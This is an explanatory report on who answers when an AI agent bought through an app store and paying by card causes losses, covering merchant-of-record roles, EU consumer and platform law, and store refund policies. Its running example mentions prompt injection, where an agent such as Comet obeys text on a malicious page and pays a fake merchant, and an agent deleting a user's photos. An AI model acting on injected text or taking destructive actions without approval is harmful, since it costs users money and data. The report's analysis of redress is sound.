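# How app stores and payment companies blur responsibility for harm done by AI agents

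## The companies that stand between a user and an AI agent's maker

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as booking a trip, paying for it or deleting files, without asking the user to approve each step. People can buy agents through a phone's app store and let them spend money through wallets, card networks and banks. When an agent causes a loss, several companies have been involved, and each can blame another. The law has no single concept of who is responsible for what an agent does, only older concepts such as seller, authorisation, defect and supplier, which lawmakers and card networks developed for shops, banks and manufacturers.

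Definitions of an agent vary. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2026), in *Agentic AI and consumers*, describes agents as systems that sense, decide and act, whereas chatbots mostly produce answers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needed a stricter definition to determine which products to count. An agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three uses of outside tools on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. Write access matters most for questions of loss. If a chatbot recommends the wrong flight, the user loses no money until somebody books it, but an agent can make the booking itself.

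An agent may still stop for approval at some steps. Four of the 30 products in the index were browser agents that asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, continued without asking once the user had started it.

### Who the parties are

The model supplier, which is furthest from the user, trains the underlying AI model and rents out access to it. The developer builds the agent and offers it to users. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but most developers rent a model from a supplier. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. The app store puts the agent on the user's phone and usually collects the subscription fee.

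The other parties become involved when the agent buys something. A wallet stores the user's card details and supplies them, or a substitute number called a token, when a payment is due. The merchant, such as an airline, sends the payment request to its acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card payments. The acquirer passes the request over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the user the card. The issuer approves or declines the payment and sends its answer back along the same route. In this chain, the company that runs the agent is called the agent provider, and it is often the developer.

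Here, an intermediary is a company that distributes an agent or carries its payments but neither builds the agent nor sells what it buys. The app store stands between the user and the developer when the user buys the agent. The wallet, the payment network and the two banks stand between the user and the merchant when the agent buys something. These are separate transactions with different contracts and rules, even though Apple and Google each operate both a store and a wallet. A wallet run by the agent's developer, as OpenAI's now is, does not count as an intermediary.

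Even specialists differ on which parties to include. In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, the lawyer David Tilbury says that liability for a payment used to fall among consumers, payment providers and merchants, and that agents add the model developer and the business that deploys the agent. He leaves out app stores, which makes sense because he is looking only at the payment.

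| Party | What it controls | What it sees | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model and the terms for using it | Text going into and out of the model | Usage fees from the developer |
| Developer | The agent's instructions, tools and limits | The user's request and the agent's steps, if it logs them | The subscription, less commission |
| App store | Admission of apps, and often billing | The app at review and the sale of the subscription | Commission |
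| Wallet | Release of the card and any approval screen | The card, the total, sometimes the items | Depends on the wallet |
| Card network | Network rules, tokens, fraud monitoring | Amount, merchant, card or token | Fees from issuers and acquirers |
| Issuer | Approval or refusal of each payment | Amount, merchant, the customer's card history | Part of the merchant's card fee, and interest on credit |
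| Acquirer | Which merchants may take cards | The merchant's card sales and disputes | A fee from the merchant |
| Merchant | The goods, the price, the return terms | The order | The sale price |

The store's earnings are the easiest to calculate. Apple moved all developers who distribute apps in the EU to a single set of terms from 1 October 2026, with a commission on digital sales (Apple, 2026). The rate is 26% for App Store apps that use Apple's payment system and 15% for developers in its small business programme, according to The Next Web (2026). On a €20 monthly subscription, ignoring tax, the store keeps €5.20 at the full rate and €3 at the lower one.

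An app store exercises most of its control before the sale. Apple checks apps against its review guidelines, which it tightened on 16 October 2026 against harmful content and deceptive conduct in app review (Mendes, 2026, *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). This review can catch an app that misrepresents what it is, but it is much less effective against an accurately described app that later makes a mistake, such as mixing up two dates.

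Payment companies, by contrast, see every purchase but know little about what led to it. In its partnership with OpenAI, Visa supplies the network along with tokens, authorisation, identification of the agent and fraud monitoring. These help establish which agent is paying and whether the card is good, but not whether the agent bought what the user wanted, such as a Friday flight. Merchants may know even less, because many agents look like ordinary visitors. Only 7 of the 30 agents in the index published stable technical identifiers that a website could check, and 6 presented themselves as a normal Chrome browser.

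The developer is usually the only party that can see both the request and the purchase, but it does not control the model it rents or the websites its agent visits. Staufer and colleagues call the result "accountability diffusion", meaning that no single company bears clear responsibility. They used public documents up to the end of 2025 and ran no tests of their own, so their finding describes how companies have divided up control and does not settle how a court would treat that division.

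### How far agent payments had spread by late 2026

AI agents have only recently begun to make payments. On 29 September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, and planned to add more than a million Shopify merchants (Fortune, 2025). By the spring of 2026 OpenAI had shelved it. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority found that businesses still gave agents limited authority in dealings with consumers, and that early shopping agents took simple actions with the user's confirmation.

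On 10 June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's agents would be able to pay, in principle, at any of the 175 million or more places that take Visa, a figure from The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Users would set spending caps and approval requirements, while Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). But two days later, Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reported from an industry panel where one speaker said that customers still could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. Security checks, missing standards and retailers' own blocks stood in the way.

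Visa (2026) announced on 2 July that agents had made live purchases from independent merchants on their ordinary websites, using cards from more than 30 European issuers. One of the merchants was the travel company lastminute.com, so an agent that books and pays for a European trip is no longer hypothetical. Visa named the banks and several merchants but did not say how many purchases agents had made, and it called this a phase of a programme, which suggests the number was small. IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026) reports that Visa said in November it wanted to open the programme to merchants, acquirers and payment providers.

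OpenAI made its second attempt on 13 November 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, open at first only to US subscribers on the Pro plan. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint check. The card network issues a token so that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card number. Constantin (2026) reports these details in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, and adds that OpenAI takes no cut for now and expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set. Some large sellers refuse purchases by agents. United Airlines said on 11 November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site.

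At the end of 2026, agents could pay with real cards at real shops in small programmes, and a human had to approve every purchase made through OpenAI's wallet. App stores may also become more involved. AppleInsider's *Apple is still considering an App Store for AI agents* (2026) reports that Apple is still considering a separate store for agents.

### One case with four losses

A single invented case runs through everything that follows. A user in the EU subscribes to a travel agent app for €20 a month through a phone's app store. The developer is a small company outside the EU. The user lets the agent pay with a bank card held in a wallet. Three things go wrong:

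- The agent books the wrong flight, non-refundable, for €900. The airline is genuine and the ticket is valid.
- The agent reads a deceptive web page and pays €300 to a fake merchant.
- The agent deletes family photos, which cost €600 to restore.

With one month's fee for an app that did its job badly, the user is out €1,820.

These cases are plausible. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines nearly the same flight booking. The agent buys non-refundable tickets for the wrong weekend, though every payment is authorised and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. This is misexecution, a purchase by an agent that had real access to the user's money but did not do what the user wanted. As for the fake merchant, security researchers showed in 2025 that Perplexity's Comet could take text on a malicious web page as a command, a weakness known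 as prompt injection.

The user can ask for three kinds of redress, meaning anything that repairs a loss. *Return of the price* gives back what the user paid for the agent itself, here €20. The user would ask the store or the developer, and which of them owes it depends partly on who is the merchant of record, the business named as seller on the card payment. *Reversal of a payment* undoes a purchase the agent made, so it could cover the €900 and the €300. The user would ask the issuer for this, either under payment law or through a chargeback, which reverses a card payment under the network's rules and normally passes the loss back to the merchant. *Compensation for damage* is money for harm the agent did. The developer is the obvious company to ask, though the law sometimes lets a user ask others in the supply chain.

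| Loss | Sum | Closest form of redress | Where the user would start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | €20 | Return of the price | App store or developer |
| Wrong flight | €900 | Reversal, failing that compensation | Issuer, then developer |
| Fake merchant | €300 | Reversal | Issuer |
| Deleted photos | €600 | Compensation | Developer |

The two card payments look alike on a bank statement, but reversing them takes money from different parties. The €300 would come from a fraudster, or from whoever let the fraudster take cards, while the €900 would come from an airline that delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The photos involve no payment to a merchant, so the payment companies have nothing to reverse. A full refund from the store, the easiest remedy for most users to find, is worth about 1% of the total.

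### Repairing harm and preventing it

A company's responsibility for preventing harm, for example by reviewing apps, checking merchants' identities or capping an agent's spending, is separate from its responsibility for repair, which means paying after something has gone wrong. An app store might have to review apps carefully but owe nothing to a user whose agent failed, while a bank might have to refund a payment that no reasonable check would have stopped.

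When asked how harm will be repaired, people in the industry often promise to prevent it. Fortune (2026) quotes Visa executive Forestell on the case where the consumer's intent and the merchant's processing were both in order but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". He said Visa was changing its tokens and data capture to make sure that this does not happen. These changes may well reduce the number of wrong flights that agents book, but they do nothing for a user who already has one.

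Responsibility for repairing harm can also be deliberately tied to responsibility for preventing it. Wagman suggests settling in advance who bears such losses, for instance by asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Whoever must pay then has a reason to prevent the harm. But the party that can prevent it most cheaply differs from loss to loss. For the photos, it is probably the developer, which decides whether its agent can delete files without asking. For the fake merchant, it could be the acquirer, which let the merchant take cards.

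### The claim to be tested

Practitioners describe a gap in the rules on liability. Wagman writes that no rule determines who bears the loss when an agent spends within its limits but against the user's wishes. Tilbury finds no guidance on liability when an agent over-orders or misreads an instruction. On the panel that Kahn covered, Courtney Robinson of the open finance company Akoya called liability "wide open" and said that companies were negotiating it among themselves. These are opinions, one of them from the founder of an AI company, and they mostly concern purchases the user did not intend. The lack of rules written for agents is also limited evidence of a gap, because general rules on refunds, payments and defective products still apply to agents.

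The thesis to test against those general rules is that each channel of redress covers only part of the harm. In the mild version, the user can recover all €1,820 but has to bring separate claims against separate companies, each with its own deadlines and standard of proof, for sums that hardly justify the trouble. In the severe version, some of the money stays lost even after the user has tried every channel. The €900 for the flight is the most likely to stay lost, because the bank, the network and the airline all did what they were supposed to do, and the one company that did not is small and outside the EU.

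## Who counts as the seller

A user with a complaint about the €20 subscription would take it to the seller. In a corner shop, the seller is easy to identify because one business agrees the sale, takes the payment and puts its name on the shop. App stores divide these roles among several companies, and a company can perform one role while denying that it performs the others.

### Four roles behind one word

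The *party to the contract* is the business that owes the user what it promised. Contract law identifies it from the terms and from how both sides behaved. The *merchant of record* is the business named on the card payment. The *collector* receives the money, sometimes only to pass it on. The *apparent seller* is whoever a customer would think is selling, judging by the screen.

In Google's US store, different companies fill these roles. The *Google Play Developer Distribution Agreement* (Google, 2024) makes the developer the merchant of record wherever Google has not taken that role itself, and Google's *Merchant of Record* page does not include the United States in its list of countries. An American who subscribes to an app therefore buys from the developer for the purposes of the card payment, but a Google affiliate collects the money and the purchase carries Google Play's branding.

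Tax law can give yet another answer. Under Apple's agreement with developers, its Australian company is the supplier of their apps for sales tax on sales to users in New Zealand, but only the developer's agent for other purposes. A company can be the seller under one set of rules but not another, so the label on an invoice or a card statement is evidence but rarely settles a dispute alone.

### How Apple and Google assign the roles

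Apple deals with EU users through an Irish company, Apple Distribution International. Under the developer agreement as of early August 2026, developers appoint this company as their "commissionaire", an agent who "concludes agreements in their own name but acts on behalf of other persons". The concept comes from civil law countries such as Germany and France. A customer who buys from a commissionaire normally has a contract with the commissionaire, not with the business it represents. Apple also issues the invoice, collects the price, deducts its commission and pays the developer the rest within 45 days of the end of the month. Apple revised the agreement on 18 August, but the changes described in PPC Land's *Apple kills EU per-install fee for 5% commission on non-App Store sales* (2026) concern fees and distribution.

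All this makes Apple look like the seller, but its consumer terms are less clear. In them, Apple describes each transaction as a contract "between you and Apple, and/or you and the entity providing the Content". It also says that it acts as the developer's agent and is not a party to the sales contract. However, customers of Apple Distribution International acquire the app licence from that company, which is the merchant of record, although the developer licenses the app. Apple uses the same merchant-of-record wording in its terms for Cyprus, an EU state.

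The most natural reading is that an EU user has two contracts, one with Apple's Irish company, Apple Distribution International, for buying the subscription and one with the developer for using the app. Apple's treatment of its own subscriptions supports this. When a mobile phone company resells an Apple service, Apple calls the phone company the merchant of record, refers to the customer's "purchase relationship" with it, and sends billing disputes to it. By the same logic, a user who buys an agent from Apple Distribution International has a purchase relationship with Apple.

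Apple tries to keep that relationship thin by controlling what the developer's contract contains. A developer may write its own end-user licence, but Apple prescribes minimum terms for it:

- The licence is between the developer and the user only, and Apple is not a party.
- The developer alone answers for warranties and support. If the app fails to meet a warranty, Apple refunds the purchase price and owes nothing more, as far as the law allows.
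- The developer also answers for product liability claims and for claims under consumer protection and privacy law.
- The licence gives the developer's name, address, telephone number and email address.
- Apple can enforce the licence against the user.

The last of these terms gives Apple rights under a contract in which its only warranty duty is to refund the price. Developers who write no licence get Apple's standard one, in which Apple disclaims warranties on the developer's behalf, excludes damages for lost data and caps the developer's total liability at $250. These terms would matter a great deal in the travel case, which involves €600 of lost photos, but they apply only as far as local law permits, and EU consumer law overrides many terms of this kind.

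The developer agreement also makes the developer "solely responsible" for all claims about the app. That promise determines whether the developer or Apple ultimately bears the cost, but it cannot take away the user's rights against Apple, because the user never agreed to it. The minimum licence terms matter to Apple because they put a similar allocation of responsibility into a contract that the user does accept.

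Google tells European users more directly who the seller is. The *Google Play Terms of Service* (Google, 2025) state that Google's Irish company, Google Commerce Limited, offers the store's content and that a buyer enters into a separate contract with that company. Google repeats this for the whole European Economic Area in its plain-language guide, *What's Google Play?*. Google is also the merchant of record, acting as the developer's agent, in all 27 EU states and the UK.

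The developer is still responsible for the app itself. Google tells users to contact the developer about defects, and it requires the developer to show contact details on the app's page and answer questions about paid products within three business days. Any separate licence is solely between developer and user. Google says it offers no commercial guarantee on content and does not intervene in users' disputes with developers, but it leaves the legal guarantee of conformity in place. That guarantee is the user's statutory right to a product that matches the contract, and a company cannot remove it by staying out of disputes.

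The same €20 agent on Google Play can have a different seller depending on which billing system takes the payment. Some developers use their own billing system, and in that case Google states that Google Commerce Limited is not the seller and has no contract with the buyer. Google also tells developers that it is neither the agent nor the merchant of record for these payments.

| Role | Subscription through Apple, EU | Subscription through Google, EU | Developer's own billing on Google Play | The €900 flight |
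|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to the contract | Apple's Irish company for the purchase, developer for the licence | Google Commerce Limited, plus the developer for any separate licence | Developer or another third party | Airline |
| Merchant of record | Apple's Irish company | Google | Usually the developer | Airline |
| Collector | Apple | Google or an affiliate | Developer's payment processor | Airline's acquirer |
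| Apparent seller | Open to argument | Open to argument | Probably the developer | Airline, or possibly the agent |

### Purchases that the agent makes

The store that sold the agent is not involved in buying the flight. The airline makes the contract of carriage and charges the card, so it has the most important roles.

OpenAI designed its shopping system so that the merchant remains the seller. The Agentic Commerce Protocol is a set of technical rules that lets an AI agent hand an order and a payment to a merchant's checkout. When a user buys something, OpenAI sends the merchant's payment processor a payment request with a maximum amount and an expiry date. The processor returns a single-use token, OpenAI forwards it to the merchant, and the merchant completes the charge. OpenAI's *Key concepts* page states that "OpenAI is not the merchant of record" under the protocol. The *Delegated Payment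 Spec* repeats this and explains that merchants process these payments like any other online sale.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's website promotes this arrangement to AI companies as a way to let users buy inside their applications "without being the merchant of record". Merchants can still refuse orders from particular agents. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* also require them to describe goods truthfully and to handle customers' concerns through the partner platform's support channels.

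OpenAI published those two technical pages before it launched ChatGPT Wallet, and a statement about the protocol does not necessarily apply to every wallet purchase. But the wallet design that OpenAI has announced also suggests that the shop is the merchant of record. The shop takes the payment itself, using the card network's token, so its name should appear on the card statement. OpenAI would become the merchant of record if it charged the user's card and then paid the shop, which is roughly what Apple does with subscriptions.

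The travel app's developer could also use that design, charging the user €900 and buying the ticket with its own money. The developer would then be the merchant of record, and a successful chargeback would take the money from the developer instead of the airline. If the developer could pay, this would be better for a user with the wrong ticket, because the loss would fall on the company whose software made the mistake. A small developer therefore has a strong reason to avoid this design.

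A company that is not the seller may still owe the user something. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's 'Instant Checkout' Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT* quotes a release in which OpenAI compared ChatGPT to "a digital personal shopper" that passes information between user and merchant. A human personal shopper who picks out a coat does not sell it, and the customer cannot return it to the shopper. But a shopper who comes back with the wrong coat has done the job badly and may have to answer for that. The comparison supports OpenAI's position that it is not the seller, but leaves open who pays when ChatGPT shops badly. It fits less well on payment, since merchants paid OpenAI a small fee for each completed purchase and the user paid nothing.

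OpenAI has since replaced Instant Checkout with checkouts that merchants control, according to *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift* (Josef, 2026). Josef writes for a payment company that sells to those merchants, but the change he describes clearly matters legally. A user who finishes the purchase on the merchant's own page sees the merchant's name when paying and is less likely to think that OpenAI is the seller.

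### What EU law does about misleading appearances

Terms and conditions assign each company a role, but most users never read them. EU law has two ways of giving weight to what the customer saw rather than to those terms.

The older one comes from a dispute over a used car that Sabrina Wathelet bought from a Belgian garage, Garage Bietheres. The car broke down within months, and when she refused to pay for the repair, the garage told her it had sold the car on behalf of a private owner. CMS's *Definition of seller within the meaning of Directive 1999/44* explains that the EU's guarantee on consumer goods did not in principle cover sales between private individuals. If the garage was only an intermediary, then, Wathelet had no guarantee. Saugmandsgaard Øe (2016) advised the Court on the case, *Wathelet* (C-149/15), in *Opinion of Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe delivered on 7 April 2016*.

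In November 2016, the Court of Justice ruled that an intermediary acting for a private seller itself counts as the seller if it has not duly informed the consumer that the owner is a private individual, whether or not the intermediary is paid, according to Osborne Clarke's summary. Lexgo's *ECJ expands concept of seller under Consumer Sales Directive* explains that consumers need to know who the seller is because the concept of seller limits whom they can pursue. The Court left the Belgian court to decide whether the garage had told Wathelet enough, based on factors such as how the garage presented the car and how large a part it played in the sale.

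*Wathelet* fits the travel app only loosely. The case concerned goods, and EU law now covers software in a separate directive on digital content. More importantly, the Court was protecting a buyer who otherwise had no professional seller to pursue. The travel app's user already has one, because the developer is a business, however small and distant. *Wathelet* would fit a hobbyist's app much better, and Google acknowledges that some providers on its store are "non-professional entities".

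In *Tiketa*, a later case, the intermediary was a Lithuanian company that sold tickets for another business, an event organiser. The Court of Justice (2022) held that such an intermediary can be a "trader" alongside the organiser (*Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 24 February 2022*). The ruling concerns the information that traders must give consumers before a distance contract, so it helps a user who was not told who was selling. It does not make the ticket company liable for a bad concert or an app store liable for a bad booking.

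English and American law reach part of the same result through the law of agency. An agent who hides that it is acting for someone else is itself bound by the contract. Apple's US terms disclose that Apple acts for the developer, which largely keeps this rule from binding Apple.

The newer EU rule is Article 6(3) of the Digital Services Act, the 2022 regulation on online intermediaries. Under Article 6(1), a company that stores other people's content is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it removes the content promptly after learning of it. Article 6(3) withdraws this protection from an online marketplace, for liability under consumer protection law, when an average consumer would conclude, from how the marketplace presents a product or handles its sale, that the product is "provided" by the marketplace itself or by someone under its "authority or control".

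The average consumer is a legal standard, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious, so a particular user's belief is not decisive. According to the Act's preamble, a platform could mislead such a person by, for example, failing to show clearly who the trader is, withholding the trader's identity until after the sale, or marketing the product under its own name.

Article 6(3) only removes a defence, so a user who passes the test still needs a rule of consumer law that makes the platform liable. For a bad subscription, that usually means showing that the platform owed the user a working product. (The EU's revised Product Liability Directive uses the same test to decide when a platform can be liable for a defective product.) The article also adds little where the platform has agreed to be the contracting party. Google Commerce Limited, for example, is responsible for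 its own contract regardless of what an average consumer would have believed.

The test is poorly suited to purchases an agent makes itself, because it assumes that a consumer looks at an offer and forms a belief about who is making it. When an agent finds, selects and pays for a flight on its own, the user may see nothing until the confirmation arrives. An agent that buys on an airline's ordinary website may also fall outside the rule, since it does not host the airline's offer as a marketplace does.

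### What the store has to know about the developer

Article 30 of the Digital Services Act makes it harder for the real trader to stay hidden. Before a trader can offer anything to EU consumers on an online marketplace, the platform must obtain the trader's name, address, telephone number and email address, an identity document or its electronic equivalent, payment account details and any entry in a trade register. The trader must also commit to offering only products and services that comply with EU law. The platform must make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable, for example against official databases, and must suspend a trader who does not correct false details. It must also show consumers the trader's name, contact details, register entry and commitment, at least on the product page.

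In the travel case, the store should therefore be able to identify the developer, even though the developer is outside the EU. This helps the user, who needs a defendant with an address to bring a claim. The check does not cover whether the agent works, or whether the developer has insurance or could pay €1,820. If the store skipped the check and the developer could not be traced, Article 54 of the Act would let the user seek compensation from the store for the loss this failure caused. The user would have to show that a traceable developer would have paid, which is hard to prove when the developer cannot be found.

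Article 30 doesn't help with the €300, because the fake merchant never applied to the app store and the agent found it on the open web. The Act also doesn't apply in the UK, although Apple and Google give UK users much the same contractual arrangements as EU users.

### The €20 subscription under the average consumer test

Several facts suggest that the store is the seller. The user finds the agent in a store with Apple's or Google's name on it and pays on the store's own screen, with a card the store already has on file. The store sends the invoice or receipt, and its name appears on the card statement. The user cancels in the store's account settings. Google's terms also state that a Google company "offers" the content.

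On the other side, the product page shows the developer's name, with contact details that both the stores' rules and Article 30 require. The app also carries the developer's own brand, which is part of Apple's definition of an application. Most smartphone owners know that the stores carry other companies' apps, and a reasonably observant consumer is unlikely to think that Apple wrote every travel app it lists.

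Much depends on what "provided" means, and the Act does not define it. If the provider is whoever supplies the subscription in return for the money, the checkout and receipt are strong evidence that the store appeared to be the provider. If the provider is whoever is responsible for the service, the developer's name and brand should usually outweigh that evidence. The preamble's examples support the second reading because they focus on whether the consumer could see the trader's identity. If an ordinary product page clearly named the developer, the user would therefore probably fail to show that the store appeared to provide the travel agent.

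Another argument rests on the words "authority or control". Apple reviews the app, decides whether to list it and normally requires subscriptions inside it to use Apple's payment system. But the test is what a consumer would believe from the presentation, and the product page shows little of that control. A badge such as "checked by the store" might make it more visible, though a consumer could reasonably take the badge to mean that the store had inspected the developer's work rather than directed it.

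The user's better argument for getting the €20 back is based on the contract. With Google's billing, the store's terms name a Google company as the other party, and Apple's commissionaire arrangement and merchant-of-record clause lead to nearly the same result. Neither contract makes the store the seller of the flight or commits it to choosing the right weekend.

The result under Article 6(3) could be different for a store that picks the agent for the user. If a user asked such a store for a trip to Lisbon and the store picked an outside developer's agent to arrange the trip, the developer's name might appear only in small print or after payment. An average consumer could then easily believe that the store was providing the service.

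## What a refund covers, and who can give it

A refund returns some or all of a product's price, whereas compensation pays for harm the product did. If a faulty €30 kettle scorches a worktop, the shop's refund covers the €30 but not the damage to the worktop.

Even the travel app's €20 fee can be hard to recover, because the company that can refund it is often not the one whose product failed.

### One subscription bought three ways

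OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions on its website, through Google Play and through Apple's App Store. OpenAI's *How do I request a refund for my ChatGPT subscription?* gives a different procedure for each.

A customer who subscribed on the web logs in and asks OpenAI for a refund through the chat in its help centre. OpenAI processes approved refunds within five to seven business days. A Google Play customer uses the same chat but also gives the date and amount of the Google order, and OpenAI may take up to ten business days. A customer who subscribed through Apple has to ask Apple, even though OpenAI built the product and can see whether the account worked.

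OpenAI's own grounds for a refund are narrow. It may give one for a billing error, a charge it confirms was unauthorised, or a documented service failure. Otherwise, a customer who has barely used the subscription can ask within seven days of the charge, and OpenAI decides whether to grant the refund. Neither dissatisfaction nor forgetting to cancel qualifies by itself. Paying for two subscriptions through different stores does not automatically qualify either, according to OpenAI's *How do I avoid being charged twice if I subscribe to ChatGPT*. Under rules like these, a user whose agent booked the wrong flight would probably get nothing, since booking a flight is substantial use and a complaint about the result is dissatisfaction.

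A customer's refund can depend more on where they live than on their complaint. Residents of the EU, the UK and Turkey get a partial refund for the unused time if they cancel within 14 days of purchase. South Koreans get a full refund within seven days if they have not used the service. Brazilians get a full first refund within seven days, and a partial one after that.

Customers can also dispute a charge with their bank, but to stop anyone from collecting twice, OpenAI will not issue a separate refund while the dispute is open or after the bank has returned the money. If the bank sides with OpenAI, the customer can ask OpenAI to reconsider the refund, but by then the seven days will usually have passed. For charges a customer does not recognise, OpenAI's *Unauthorized ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges* recommends contacting the bank immediately as well as OpenAI, but contacting the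 bank can start a dispute, which blocks the refund.

Cancelling is separate from getting a refund, and it also depends on where the customer subscribed. Deleting an OpenAI account cancels a subscription that OpenAI bills directly, but someone who subscribed through Apple or Google could delete the account and keep paying for the subscription.

### How Apple and Google decide

Apple takes refund requests through a page called Report a Problem. The user picks a reason and a purchase, and Apple gives an update within 24 to 48 hours. Apple does not list which reasons succeed, and its current instructions give no deadline for asking, though a magazine guide on Readly (2022) put the limit at 90 days from purchase. Some versions of Apple's terms include the sentence "All Transactions are final", but the EU version does not.

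The developer can influence Apple's decision but does not make it. When a user asks for a refund, Apple notifies the developer's server, and the developer can reply with data about the purchase if the customer has consented. Apple's *ConsumptionRequest* lists what the developer may send:

- how much of the purchase the customer has used, although Apple calculates this itself for renewing subscriptions
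- whether the app delivered a purchase that works properly
- whether the customer had a free trial or sample first
- which outcome the developer prefers: a full refund, a partial one or a refusal

The developer's preference is one of several factors in Apple's refund decision, according to Apple's *refundPreference*. An earlier version of the system, described in Apple's *Send Consumption Information V1*, gave developers 12 hours to answer and accepted more personal data. The data in Apple's *Interface ConsumptionRequest* includes the age of the customer's account, time spent in the app, and lifetime spending and refunds.

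This kind of data suits games much better than agents. A player who has used up a pack of extra lives has received what they paid for. But an agent's user may have used the subscription by letting the agent book the wrong flight, so heavy use could count against the refund requests of the people harmed most. The developer could report that the purchase did not work properly, but it has little reason to do so.

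Under Google's *Apps, games, & in-app purchases (including subscriptions) refund policies*, a customer may get a refund from Google within 48 hours of buying, depending on the details. After that, Google tells the customer to contact the developer, who can issue refunds under its own policies and the law.

Even when two companies can refund the same purchase, a customer may not get a refund from either. In *Accidentally Subscribed to ChatGPT Pro via Google Play*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer who had chosen the wrong plan in April 2025 wrote that Google had refused a refund, that OpenAI's form would not submit and that nobody had answered in the chat. This is one person's complaint, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

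Google usually refuses refunds to customers who gave their account or payment details to someone else. Its policy mentions friends and family members but not software, so it is unclear how Google would treat a user who let an agent buy things on Google Play. Customers have 120 days to report a Play charge that neither they nor anyone they know made.

An app store can issue a refund and make the developer pay for it. Android Authority reproduces a notice in which Google told developers that it would deduct all refunds from their payouts, including those made after the first 48 hours. Google can therefore recover a refund from the developer while it still owes that developer money.

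### When the app sends the user to another checkout

App stores can easily refund payments made through their own billing systems. Courts and regulators have made it easier for apps to avoid those systems, mainly because of the commissions the stores charge.

In the United States, the change came from a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. In 2021 a federal court ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them. In April 2025 the court held Apple in contempt and banned it from charging any commission on those purchases. The next day, Apple told developers that US apps could include such links without special permission (MacRumors, 2025). In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but sent the commission ban back to the lower court, in an opinion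 reprinted in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026).

Apple has taken the case to the Supreme Court, which will hear it on 11 January 2027. The question is whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction does not mention the conduct, according to the US Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). The outcome will affect Apple's fees more than users' refunds. As of mid-November 2026, Apple took no commission on US purchases made through external links and had asked the lower court to approve rates of 5% to 15%. Apple must allow the links even if it wins, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

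In the EU, the pressure on Apple came from the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 regulation on the largest platforms. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting developers from steering users to offers elsewhere (Xinhua, *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction*, 2026). Under Apple's EU terms from 1 October 2026, a developer can use another payment processor inside the app or send users to a website, another store or another app.

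Apple's *Payment options on the App Store in the EU* says Apple "won't be able to assist customers with refunds" for purchases made through a developer's payment processor. These purchases do not appear in the user's App Store purchase history, and Report a Problem does not cover them. The developer has to handle complaints itself. Before the user pays, Apple shows a notice that the user is dealing with the developer and not with Apple, but the user can switch this notice off for later purchases. The payment processor must have a procedure for requesting refunds and disputing unauthorised payments, but Apple does not specify when the processor has to grant a refund.

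Apple still earns a commission on many of these sales. For a €20 subscription in its first year, ignoring tax, the amounts are:

| Where the user pays | Apple's standard commission | Commission from a small developer | Who handles the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's payment system | €5.20 | €3 | Apple |
| Another processor inside the app | €4 | €2 | Developer |
| Developer's website, within seven days of tapping a link | €3 | €2 | Developer |

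If the travel app's developer is in Apple's small business programme, moving the payment to another processor costs Apple €1 and relieves it of handling refunds. The user gives up more, because with the developer's own checkout they may have to pursue a small company outside the EU instead of a large one with an address in Cork. EU consumers can generally sue a foreign business in their home courts if it targets their country, but collecting on the judgment abroad could cost far more than €20.

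Outside checkout has one advantage for the user. A developer that accepts it was at fault can return the money itself, whereas with Apple's billing it can only tell Apple that it would prefer a refund. The better checkout for the user therefore depends largely on the developer, and users usually know little about the developer when they subscribe.

### Rights that store policies cannot remove

Stores can offer more generous refunds than the law requires, but no store policy can take away certain rights of EU and UK consumers, including the right to change their minds about a purchase and protection if the product is faulty.

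#### Changing one's mind

Under the EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys at a distance normally has 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. If the seller never explained this right, the consumer gets up to another year. SiliconANGLE (2014) linked the directive to the 14-day return policy Apple introduced for digital purchases at the end of that year. EU law has also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites or apps since June 2026. Apple's *Right of withdrawal* describes such a function, called "Withdraw Purchase", in the user's purchase history and promises repayment within 14 days. For subscriptions, Apple offers withdrawal only after the initial purchase, not after each renewal.

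The right has a large exception for digital content, meaning data supplied in digital form, such as a film or a downloaded game. Consumers lose the right once delivery begins if they agreed to immediate delivery and acknowledged that they would lose it. Without this exception, people could watch a film and then return it.

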